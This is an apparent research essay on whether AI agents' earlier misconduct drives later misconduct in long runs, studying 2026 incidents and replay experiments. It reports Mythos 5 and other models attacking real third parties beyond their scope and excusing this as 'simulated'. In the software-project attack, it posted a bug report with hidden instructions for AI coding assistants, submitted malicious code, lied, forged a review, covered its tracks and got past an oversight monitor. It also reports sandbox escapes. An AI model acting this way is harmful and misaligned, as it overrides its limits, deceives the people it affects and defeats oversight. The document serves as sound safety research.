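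Hundreds of actions later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped its attack. This recovery was partly luck. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point and let it continue for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays. Replacing the company's name with an invented one reduced that rate to zero.

Researchers then inserted different statements into the model's reasoning at the same point. The model backed off in every replay with an assertion that the situation was real, in 14 per cent of replays with a neutral statement, and in none with an assertion that the internet was simulated.

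This experiment has the kind of control that the reminder test lacks. The neutral statement also interrupts the model's reasoning, so the difference between 14 and 100 per cent must come from the content of the statement. A sentence that appears to be the model's own thought can therefore determine what the model does next. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences against blackmail had almost no effect, but those were arguments against an action, while this one settled a factual question on which the model's decision depended.

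The result shows that a sentence in the model's reasoning can influence its actions, but it doesn't establish a loop, because the researchers wrote the decisive sentence themselves and measured only the next few actions. To establish a loop, they would need to show that one claim about a simulation led the model to write more such claims, and that these later claims kept the attack going after they deleted the first. The 100 per cent figure also shows that this model's course was easy to reverse after more than 1,200 actions if the right fact appeared in its reasoning.

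The 5.5 per cent figure is harder to interpret. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. If the decisions are strongly correlated, so that a model that continues once nearly always continues again, some runs might never stop. This second case would be entrenchment. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth, but researchers could find out with longer replays.

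When Anthropic replayed the deliberation with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real targets, but in every replay it still tried to finish the task by looking for other targets that might be simulated. It was also more open about its bias than Mythos 5. When questioned after its deliberation, it at least partly conceded in every answer that its reasoning had been biased, and in 28 per cent of answers it changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real.

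### Impossible tasks and missing exits

The internal model kept searching, which suggests a more ordinary cause for much of the misconduct. It had a task it could no longer complete and no clear way to end it. To test whether a way out mattered, researchers changed the instructions to let the model stop without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model gave up within four turns in every replay from the point where it discovered that its target was gone. It gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of replays from the later point, where it was deliberating about whether the internet was real.

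The model's course may have become harder to reverse, which would explain this difference. But by the later point the model had also found a working route to other machines and had new options to explore, which could explain it too. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the model the same route at the earlier point.

The early version of Opus 4.6 shows even more clearly how a faulty environment can keep a run going. After making its target unreachable, it tried to end the task, but the command failed. It tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it attacked a third party's machine, and it continued until it had used up its token budget. In its reasoning, it described the attacks 87 per cent of the time as aimed at parts of the exercise, and it never called its surroundings simulated. Its repeated attempts to stop do not fit with its having taken on a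 lasting malicious persona.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that the permission did not cover such a system.

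At baseline, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real site in about 69 per cent of replays. Editing the transcript to include a registration record showing an established business left the rate almost unchanged at 67 per cent. Adding a banner that said access was not permitted cut it to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was harmless reading. A firmer message in the user's turn cut the rate to zero. The model seems to have continued because it wrongly assumed it had permission, and supplying the missing information was enough to correct its behaviour.

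Opus 4.7 made this mistake about the same company in all four of its runs. The runs had separate histories, so something they shared, such as the similar name, probably mattered more than any chance event in one run. But the model sometimes found traces in the company's system that other AI agents may have left, and these could have strengthened its impression that the site was part of the exercise.

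The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that telling a model it had no internet access may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real. The company now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the connection turns out to work. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and the model would have to explain it away.

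None of these causes requires self-conditioning, and some were present throughout the runs. They better explain why the models began to misbehave than why Mythos 5's answers changed during its run or why a reminder's effect faded after one turn. Anthropic also found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned task, tried to hide evidence of their actions or worked with other agents. Of the four claims about self-conditioning, the incidents provide some evidence for influence and survival, but very little for spread.

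### Other models on the same transcripts

Anthropic also gave the transcripts to newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Each newer model wrote a single turn, starting just before the point where the original model committed to a harmful course. The table gives the approximate percentage of replays in which the newer model did not go ahead with that course.

| Transcript | Model that wrote it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
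|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23 | 100 | 85 |
| Internal research model | near 0 | near 0 | 75 |
| Opus 4.7 | 17 | 48 | 82 |

In each case, the model that wrote the transcript was the most likely to go ahead, or close to it. This is to be expected, because Anthropic chose points where that model had gone ahead, so the high rate does not by itself show that a model follows its own history more readily than another model would. Choosing a point where the original model stopped can likewise raise its rate of stopping. At the later point where the internal model had recognised a real company and stopped, it backed off more often than every other model except Mythos 5.1.

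As in other continuation tests, the newer models were reading another model's history, so their lower rates of harm don't show how they would behave after their own lapses. Anthropic also warns that replayed models may simply continue harm already in the transcript.

### Starting again in a simulation

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents so that each model started from the beginning instead of inheriting a history. Models could complete the task only by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The rate was 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

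The models began these runs without a record of misconduct, so the first harmful act must have come from the situation and the model's existing tendencies. The gap between 82 and about 30 per cent also suggests differences in training, although training could also affect how strongly a model responds to its own earlier steps. Because the main measure counts a run as harmful after a single severe action, it can't show whether one such action made the next more likely.

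The exact rates depend heavily on the test design. An automated tester created the scenarios and tried to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. In every harmful run, the model believed that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people or accounts it encountered as bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated.

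Newer models did not always behave better. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21 and 22 per cent of runs, fewer than the newer Opus 5. Mythos 5 appears unusually harmful rather than part of a steady decline in harm from older to newer models. In separate software and data-engineering tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent for Opus 5, none for Mythos 5.1 and 70 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6.

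The newer models' restraint could also come from recognising tests more easily. In related simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues found that recent Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested, but could not tell how much of the improvement this explained.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that training affects biased reasoning. While developing Mythos 5, it left out a few training tasks that a legitimate obstacle had made impossible, and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Researchers were unsure of the tasks' quality and thought they might make the model lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from partway through training that averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Further training with a wider set of alignment tasks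 lowered the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version of Mythos 5.

Anthropic did not find a single cause for the bias. Many training environments are simulated, which may lead models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, Mythos 5 used this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing passwords on mock websites. But the behaviour became less common during training, so the rewards do not seem to have consistently encouraged it.

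It is also unclear whether the additional alignment tasks make a model less likely to start acting harmfully, better able to stop once it has started, or both. Repeating the reminder experiment on the two versions could help answer this. If the version with more alignment training still stopped in 90 per cent of replays when three of its own turns followed the reminder, the training would have reduced momentum as well as the initial bias.

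## Escalation in other long agent runs

Behavior got worse over several other long runs, as we would expect from a self-conditioning loop. In the best-documented case, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026 and became more deceptive over about 34 hours. Obstacles and a prepared plan explain much of what happened. Researchers have since replayed the run many times, but they changed the facts about the target rather than the model's record of its own misconduct.

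### The attack on a software project

UK AISI tested seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the actions by Mythos 5 came from 9 of its 43 runs.

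In the most serious run, Mythos 5 could not get into its assigned network. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a stranger's project, which it wrongly took to be part of the test. GitHub immediately suspended the first two accounts the model created, but a third worked. The model used it to post a false bug report containing hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. In its notes, the model planned that if nobody responded, it would submit malicious code disguised as a fix for the bug.

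The model then submitted the code. Willison (2026), a software developer, summarises the later events from UK AISI's technical report. The model emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the model denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and planned to post the reviewer's comment a few minutes after the denial so the two would not look coordinated. UK AISI adds that the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

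### Whether each act led to the next

Until the public warning, the model mostly tried new methods because earlier ones had failed. It had written down the malicious code change as a fallback before submitting it, which looks more like working through a list than a change of character. The system prompt also told it not to give up if its first approach failed. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But UK AISI says this difficulty doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

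The cover-up is a clearer case of misconduct leading to more misconduct, since the model would have had no warning to deny if it had not submitted malicious code. But much of this influence came through the outside world, because the warning put the plan at risk and lying was a way to save it. This is different from a model becoming more willing to lie because it has read its own lies.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by having someone else submit the malicious code, then giving the model the same warning in a task that still depends on getting the code accepted. If the model lied just as readily to protect that code, its own record would not be the main reason.

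The actions also clustered within runs. Mythos 5 took 17 actions across 43 runs, and 9 of those runs contained at least one. If the actions had fallen at random, we would expect about 14 runs to contain one. A loop within each run could produce this pattern, but so could differences between runs in how solvable the task appeared. The count also depends on how UK AISI divided a continuous attack into separate actions.

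The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Das and colleagues likewise showed that agents told to be misaligned can pass that stance to later sessions. Analyzing one context at a time would miss this kind of spread.

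### Replays that changed the facts about the target

To find out why Mythos 5 kept going, Järviniemi and colleagues cut off the saved transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code. They summarized it, edited the summary and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool results.

Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. But when they asked it directly, it said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope once the summary included about four clarifications.

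In all these experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading word "personas" in the original summary with neutral terms, so the attack did not depend on that word.

An instruction had much more effect than the added facts. When the summary also included a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack and to undo what it had already done, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Its course was therefore usually reversible, although 12 per cent is a high failure rate for such an explicit order.

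None of the 16 clarifications removed the record of the agent's earlier misconduct. The summary still described the working account and the false bug report, and its ranked list of next steps still included the malicious code change. The model may have continued because of this record or the plan, or it may have been going to attack anyway.

Two more versions of the summary could help distinguish these possibilities. One would leave out the account and the bug report but keep the plan, and the other would do the reverse. Because the model attacked every time with the existing summary, even a small experiment could detect a substantial drop. If removing the record lowered the true rate to 80 per cent, the chance of seeing 25 attacks in 25 runs would be only about 0.4 per cent.

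Järviniemi and colleagues tested nine other models on the same continuations. Across all ten models, 42 per cent of the 2,250 runs continued the attack, which included preparing for further harmful actions. Models that did not continue typically left the earlier acts against the maintainer in place, as also happened in other continuation evaluations.

### The same temptation with a clean record

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges to see how often models would start such an attack. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. In the two published examples, the agent had worked for more than 14 hours in one and more than 19 in the other, and had used the out-of-scope scoring host only to run the permitted progress check. The table shows how often each model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason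 it gave when it did not complete the attack.

| Model | Attempted delivery (% of runs) | Main reason for not completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harmful or out of scope |
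| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harmful or out of scope |

Mythos 5 often attacked without any earlier attack in its context, so its record in the real run can't be the only cause. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attempted delivery when they started with a clean record, but both frequently continued the attack when they were given the summary from the real run. Their results are more suggestive of self-conditioning, since a history of misconduct may have made them more willing to misbehave.

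But the summary from the real run also gave them a working account, a chosen target and a plan. This matters particularly for GPT-5.5, which mainly cited practical obstacles when it didn't attack. The replays also counted preparing an attack as continuing, while the table counts only attempts to deliver the code. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same account, target and plan, and vary only whether the agent had already done something wrong.

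GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because the model may not have behaved as it would in a real test. In 89 per cent of runs, it wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

The challenges also provide rare data on runs that escalated only partway. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded five stages, from investigating an outside target to delivering malicious code. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs but attempted delivery in only about 16. At least 38 runs therefore did something clearly wrong without reaching the final stage. We can't count all of these as recoveries, because 153 of the 200 runs ended when the context was full.

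For the other models, the share of runs in which they tried to influence a human reviewer was closer to the share in which they created a fake identity. A model that creates a fake identity usually does so to influence someone, so both steps may come from a single decision to attack rather than from one lapse leading to the next.

### A growing belief that the target was simulated

Järviniemi and colleagues found better evidence of self-conditioning in what Mythos 5 said about its target. In the 25 continuations with all 16 clarifications, they asked the model after every turn whether the maintainer was real. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid reasons for this.

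New evidence can't easily explain the change. In 18 of the runs, another model judged that the tool results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in only one did it judge that they supported a link.

The growing record of its own attack may have led Mythos 5 to justify itself, but the clarifications also moved further back in the context with each turn. As with the fading reminders in the other Mythos 5 incident, only a control with as many harmless turns could rule out this distance as the cause.

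The model continued the attack in all 25 runs, so its conduct had no room to worsen. Its growing confidence could have helped keep the attack going, but it can't have raised the share of runs in which the model attacked.

Some of the invalid reasons closely resemble the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own choices as evidence about the world. In 21 per cent of the answers, the model argued that the project must belong to the exercise because it matched the exercise's theme, but the model had found the project by searching for that theme. In 2 per cent of answers, it cited the bug report or code change that it had submitted itself.

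These mistakes were much less common than some others. In 90 per cent of answers, the model cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, but human programmers often keep such files too. This error doesn't depend on anything the model had done, although a bias towards finishing the task could explain why its mistakes all favoured carrying on.

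### Breakdowns in a simulated business

Long runs can also go badly wrong without deception or an attack. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. These failures often began with an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order. Some agents then fell into loops of irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

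Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when a run failed and when the model's context filled up, which counts against the idea that the agents failed because they ran out of memory. Self-conditioning would explain why an agent kept building on a false belief, but the simulation also kept charging the fee, which gave the agent a new reason to complain each day. Correcting the original mistake in the agent's record and rerunning the model from several later points would show how long the mistake kept affecting the agent's behavior.

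Even if the agent's own text sustained these loops, they are evidence of entrenched confusion rather than misalignment. A model that reports an imaginary crime has lost track of its situation but may still be trying to do what it thinks is right.

### The missing count of recoveries

We mostly hear about runs that ended dramatically. Before publishing its September assessment, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and later discovered a fourth in a set the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. UK AISI has also searched about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

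Searches like these can show that severe incidents are rare, but not how often an agent commits a minor lapse and then returns to honest work. Judging whether lapses tend to escalate requires that figure.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 runs contain a minor early lapse, and 10 of those end in a serious attack, as does one of the other 9,000. Then 99 per cent of the runs with an early lapse end without an attack. But if developers published only the attacks, 10 of the 11 published runs would contain an early lapse, and escalation would look like the normal result of one. An early lapse would still be a useful warning sign, because attacks are 90 times as common in runs that have one.

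The way runs end creates another bias. UK AISI noticed the July incident because the agent had used an anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, and UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. If severe misconduct is more likely to get a run stopped, the worst act will tend to come near the end of the record even when the agent's behaviour isn't getting worse over time.

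For a fair count, researchers would need to choose runs before knowing how they ended, and include ordinary ones. They would need to rate every step by the same standard, without seeing what came later. They would also need to record each opportunity to misbehave, since an agent whose tests all pass has no failed result to falsify. After a first lapse, they would need to let the run continue in a setting where further misconduct could do no harm. They could then compare the agent's later behaviour with its behaviour at the same stage of the same task in runs without a lapse.

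Such a count would need many runs. If 5 per cent of runs with an early lapse ended in serious misconduct, compared with 1 per cent of other runs, researchers would need about 280 runs of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only one run in 100 contained an early lapse, they would have to collect about 28,000 runs to find that many. UK AISI has searched more transcripts than that, but those transcripts average only about 100 messages, which may be too few to show whether an agent recovers.

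Even a large difference would not prove that the lapses caused the later misconduct, because an agent can meet different obstacles in two runs of the same task. Researchers would still need to test some of the lapses by resampling, including ones the agent recovered from.

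## Whether what persists is a persona, a plan or a belief

If an agent's earlier misconduct helps keep it misbehaving, the agent may have taken on a persona, but it may instead be copying the form of its earlier steps, following a plan, or relying on a belief that excuses the plan. The evidence from the cyber-test incidents fits a plan supported by excuses better than a new persona. The strongest evidence that a model can take on a broadly misaligned persona comes from models whose weights researchers had changed.

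### Four candidates and what each predicts

Suppose that by step 200, the agent that falsified a test at step 40 has falsified several more. Any of these could explain it:

- **Surface pattern:** its log entries all end in "pass", and it writes the next one to match.
- **Plan:** it has decided to meet the speed target and hide any failures.
- **Belief:** it has concluded that the tests are broken, so their failures don't matter.
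- **Persona:** it is writing as a dishonest engineer would.

An experimenter could tell these apart by interrupting the run in different ways.

| What carries over | Unrelated question midway | Change of task | Correction of a false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface pattern | Normal answer | Misconduct continues only if the new task has similar steps | Little change |
| Plan | Normal answer | Misconduct ends, unless the plan also serves the new task | The agent drops the blocked step and looks for another route |
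| Belief | Normal answer, unless the belief is relevant | Misconduct continues where the belief still seems to apply | Misconduct stops |
| Persona | More dishonest or harmful answers | Misconduct takes new forms | Misconduct continues with a new excuse |

Asking the agent an unrelated question is the best test for a persona. For example, someone might ask it at step 200 whether a seller should tell a buyer about a car's faulty brakes. Only a persona, not a plan or a belief, should make much difference to the answer.

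The test is imperfect because a persona can depend on the situation. The model that took on Hitler's persona from facts about his life did so mainly when a question carried particular tags. A persona, a plan and a belief can also occur together, as when an agent with a plan talks itself into a belief that justifies the plan.

New kinds of misconduct are weaker evidence of a persona than they seem, because a single plan may require several kinds. Getting malicious code accepted, for example, may require a false identity, a lie and a forged review. Misconduct that doesn't help with the task would be clearer evidence of a persona.

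### Traits as directions in a model's activations

Researchers can also look for a persona inside the model. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, like the Assistant Axis, but for a single trait, such as malice or sycophancy. *PERSONA* (2026) describes one way to find such a vector. A language model takes a description of the trait and writes some system prompts that encourage it, others that suppress it, and a set of questions. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the vector is

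v = (average activations with the trait encouraged) − (average activations with the trait suppressed).

The dot product of v with the activations from a new reply gives a score for the trait.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested whether such scores reflect the strength of a trait in the prompt. A language model wrote five system prompts for each of five levels of a trait, and the scores rose roughly linearly with the level. The weights stayed the same, so the difference came from context alone. But those prompts described the trait directly, whereas an agent's context contains only a record of what it did.

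A high score can also mean more than one thing. An agent that reads its own false log entry might score high for dishonesty because it recognises the entry as dishonest, not because it is about to lie. An experimenter could check this by putting the same entry in a tool result and seeing whether the score rises as much. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise cautions that these vectors summarise a model's internal state without fully explaining how it works.

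### Features that cause broad misbehaviour

Stronger evidence for personas comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow field at a time. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they chose 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning. They tested each by adding it to the model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

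The most influential feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which is why it is called the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models' answers less misaligned. This is good evidence that a model can represent a type of bad character internally and that this representation can affect its answers on many subjects.

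But these experiments produced broad misbehaviour by changing the model's weights or directly editing its activations. Wang and colleagues found that context alone can also strongly activate the toxic persona feature when a jailbreak tells the model to play a character. A record of falsified tests contains no such request, so it might activate the feature much less or not at all.

The experiment closest to the falsified test used models trained to cheat on real coding problems. These models gave no misaligned answers to the main evaluation questions, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active in a model trained this way. Training a model to cheat can therefore make it dishonest in other ways without making it openly malicious.

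The misalignment was also easy to reverse. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misaligned answers, and correct health advice worked almost as well. A persona that an agent picked up from its context might fade just as easily after some ordinary work, but these experiments don't test that.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

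Fine-tuning doesn't always produce the same persona. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, compared how such models behave with how they describe themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one.

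But the second group also gave harmful answers. Over ten attempts at each of 350 questions, the legal model gave at least one harmful answer to 92 per cent of the questions, compared with 87 to 93 per cent for the models that called themselves misaligned. Counting only the worst of ten attempts makes all these models look more consistently harmful than they are. If each answer had a 22 per cent chance of being harmful, about 92 per cent of questions would still get at least one harmful answer.

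Models in the second group also failed to identify their harmful answers as their own. The insecure-code model picked its own answer from a pair 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless and 14 per cent of the time when it was very harmful. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that narrow fine-tuning does not produce a single, coherent malicious persona.

A dishonest character would also deny being misaligned, so self-descriptions can't rule one out. But in a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, which suggests the models represent the two separately.

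All these models had changed weights, so an agent that misbehaves because of its context may differ from them. Even so, anyone who interrupts an agent to look for a persona should give it a chance to act dishonestly instead of asking it to describe itself, because an agent that falsifies tests might sincerely call itself honest.

### Inconsistent failures and sustained plans

A lasting persona or plan might be expected to make an agent fail in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency by having models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into

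error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from one attempt to another. Their measure of incoherence is

incoherence = variance ÷ error.

It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

The models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but even among attempts at the same task, those of above-average length were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally successful. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

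However, their measure compares separate attempts, while a sustained plan involves consistency within one attempt. If an agent meets 20 failed tests in every run and falsifies each in 10 per cent of runs, then using squared error, as Hägele and colleagues did for coding tasks, bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so incoherence is 90 per cent. The result is the same whether the agent falsifies all 20 tests in one run out of ten and none in the others, or about two tests at random in every run.

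Only the all-or-nothing pattern would suggest a lasting plan or persona. Researchers could detect it by counting the falsified tests in each run, because the variance of that count would be 36 in the all-or-nothing case and 1.8 in the random case.

This example also shows that rare misconduct will always look incoherent on this measure, because incoherence equals 1 minus the failure rate. But misconduct can be entirely consistent once a plan is under way. Mythos 5 continued its attack on the software project in all 25 replays that included every clarification about the target, which would give an incoherence of zero.

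Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clearly defined goals. They expect bias to dominate in very capable models if training rewards the wrong goal. An agent that learned to falsify tests because its graders didn't notice might therefore fail much more consistently than the models in their experiments.

### Unrelated questions in the middle of a run

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models unrelated questions partway through long coding sessions in which the agents had not misbehaved. They copied the record of a real session at several points, asked the model a question such as which programming language it liked best, and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure.

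A model might say it had no preferences after filler, but choose Python and explain why after a real session. An AI judge rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer matched an assistant's usual manner. For 17 of 23 models, the average rating was at least 0.3 points lower after a real session than after filler. The gap had often appeared by the first measurement, didn't grow steadily after that, and usually survived compaction.

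A favourite programming language isn't a sign of misalignment, and the ratings measure manner rather than values. The particular history also seems to have mattered little, since shuffled and unrelated sessions had a similar effect. Ding and colleagues report contexts of about 30,000 characters, so the models can have read only a small part of a session with more than 9,000 steps. This may be one reason the gap did not grow.

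The same method could test a misbehaving agent for a persona if the agent were compared with an honest one at a similar stage of similar work. If it were compared with a new conversation, researchers could mistake the ordinary effects of a coding session for the effects of misconduct. The questions would also have to make dishonesty tempting, for example by asking the agent to advertise a product with a known fault. Anthropic has published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so at least one suitable run is available.

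### What the incidents suggest

Anthropic's follow-up questions were about the situation, such as whether the target was real, so they can't show whether a persona had affected the model's answers on other subjects. Its other experiments come closer to testing what happens when the task changes or a factual error is corrected.

The closest thing to a change of task was an offer to let the internal research model stop without penalty. The model always accepted this offer just after losing its target. A model with a persona bent on causing damage would have had no reason to accept, but one following a plan to complete the exercise would no longer need the plan once it could stop.

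Factual corrections affected the models differently. Opus 4.7 mostly stopped when it learned that it had no permission, so its misconduct seems to have depended on a false belief. The other two models behaved more as if they had a plan. Once it was clear that the internet was real, the internal model always looked for a simulated alternative, and Mythos 5 sometimes did.

Mythos 5 may not have needed the excusing belief to attack the software project. In replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, it often attacked even when it would admit the harm if asked. This fits either a plan or a persona, but an explicit instruction to stop usually worked, which counts against a persona determined to do harm.

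A surface pattern explains little of what Mythos 5 did, because registering an email account, writing malicious code and using stolen credentials have little in common. Such a pattern might explain part of the momentum effect, in which a few more turns of the same activity made a reminder less effective.

Anthropic judged that none of the models had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. This is evidence against a persona with aims of its own, but a persona can also consist of traits, such as the recklessness Anthropic describes in the models' conduct. However, Mythos 5 was just as willing to take severely harmful actions in simulations that it began with a clean record, so its recklessness was probably an existing tendency and not a persona that developed during the run. The false identities and lies in the attack on the software project are little evidence of a persona either, because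 they all served to get the malicious code accepted.

### Signs of unspoken doubt

If Mythos 5 didn't fully believe that the internet was simulated, its stated belief may have been an excuse for the plan rather than the reason for it. Anthropic used two tools to look for hidden doubts. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Natural language autoencoders turn activations into written descriptions, which sometimes contain made-up details.

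In text where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. The autoencoders described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated, although the model had not written nearby that it was real. A useful control would be to measure how often the autoencoders describe a simulated system as real.

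The autoencoders also described the model as rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers in which it said that its actions were harmless. Anthropic points out that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may simply summarise what the model was writing, since it was arguing that its environment was simulated and would probably have carried on afterwards.

Anthropic tried to rule out this kind of false alarm with the internal research model. When asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoders consistently found rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If the comparison used only the other 15 answers, this result would mean little, because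 at the same rate of about 5 per cent there would be nearly an even chance of finding no cases.

Anthropic regards these readings as inconclusive, and they are weaker evidence than the replays. They give some support to the idea that Mythos 5's plan shaped what it said about its environment. They provide almost no evidence about a persona, because Anthropic was looking for doubts and excuses rather than a trait such as malice.

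### Lasting harm without a persona

An agent's plan and its excuses for that plan can do lasting harm even if its character never changes. Mythos 5's plan persisted through two compactions, and 15 outside machines installed its malicious package. A plan can also outlast the persona that produced it, because a later agent may act on an earlier one's notes, as in the experiments by Das and colleagues.

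This kind of misconduct may also be harder to detect. An agent with a harmful plan could answer every unrelated question honestly and pass a test for a misaligned persona. Its excuses can also mislead overseers. For example, Anthropic's monitor judged Mythos 5's actions acceptable because of the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation.

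The best reason to worry more about a persona than a plan is that a plan usually ends with its task, while a persona could also cause harm in the next one. Whether a model adopts a harmful plan also depends on its existing tendencies. Anthropic tested this in a simplified simulation of a real incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The simulation included a message board where other agents had left instructions for the attack. None of the eight production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. All the models had access to the instructions, so the difference probably came from training.
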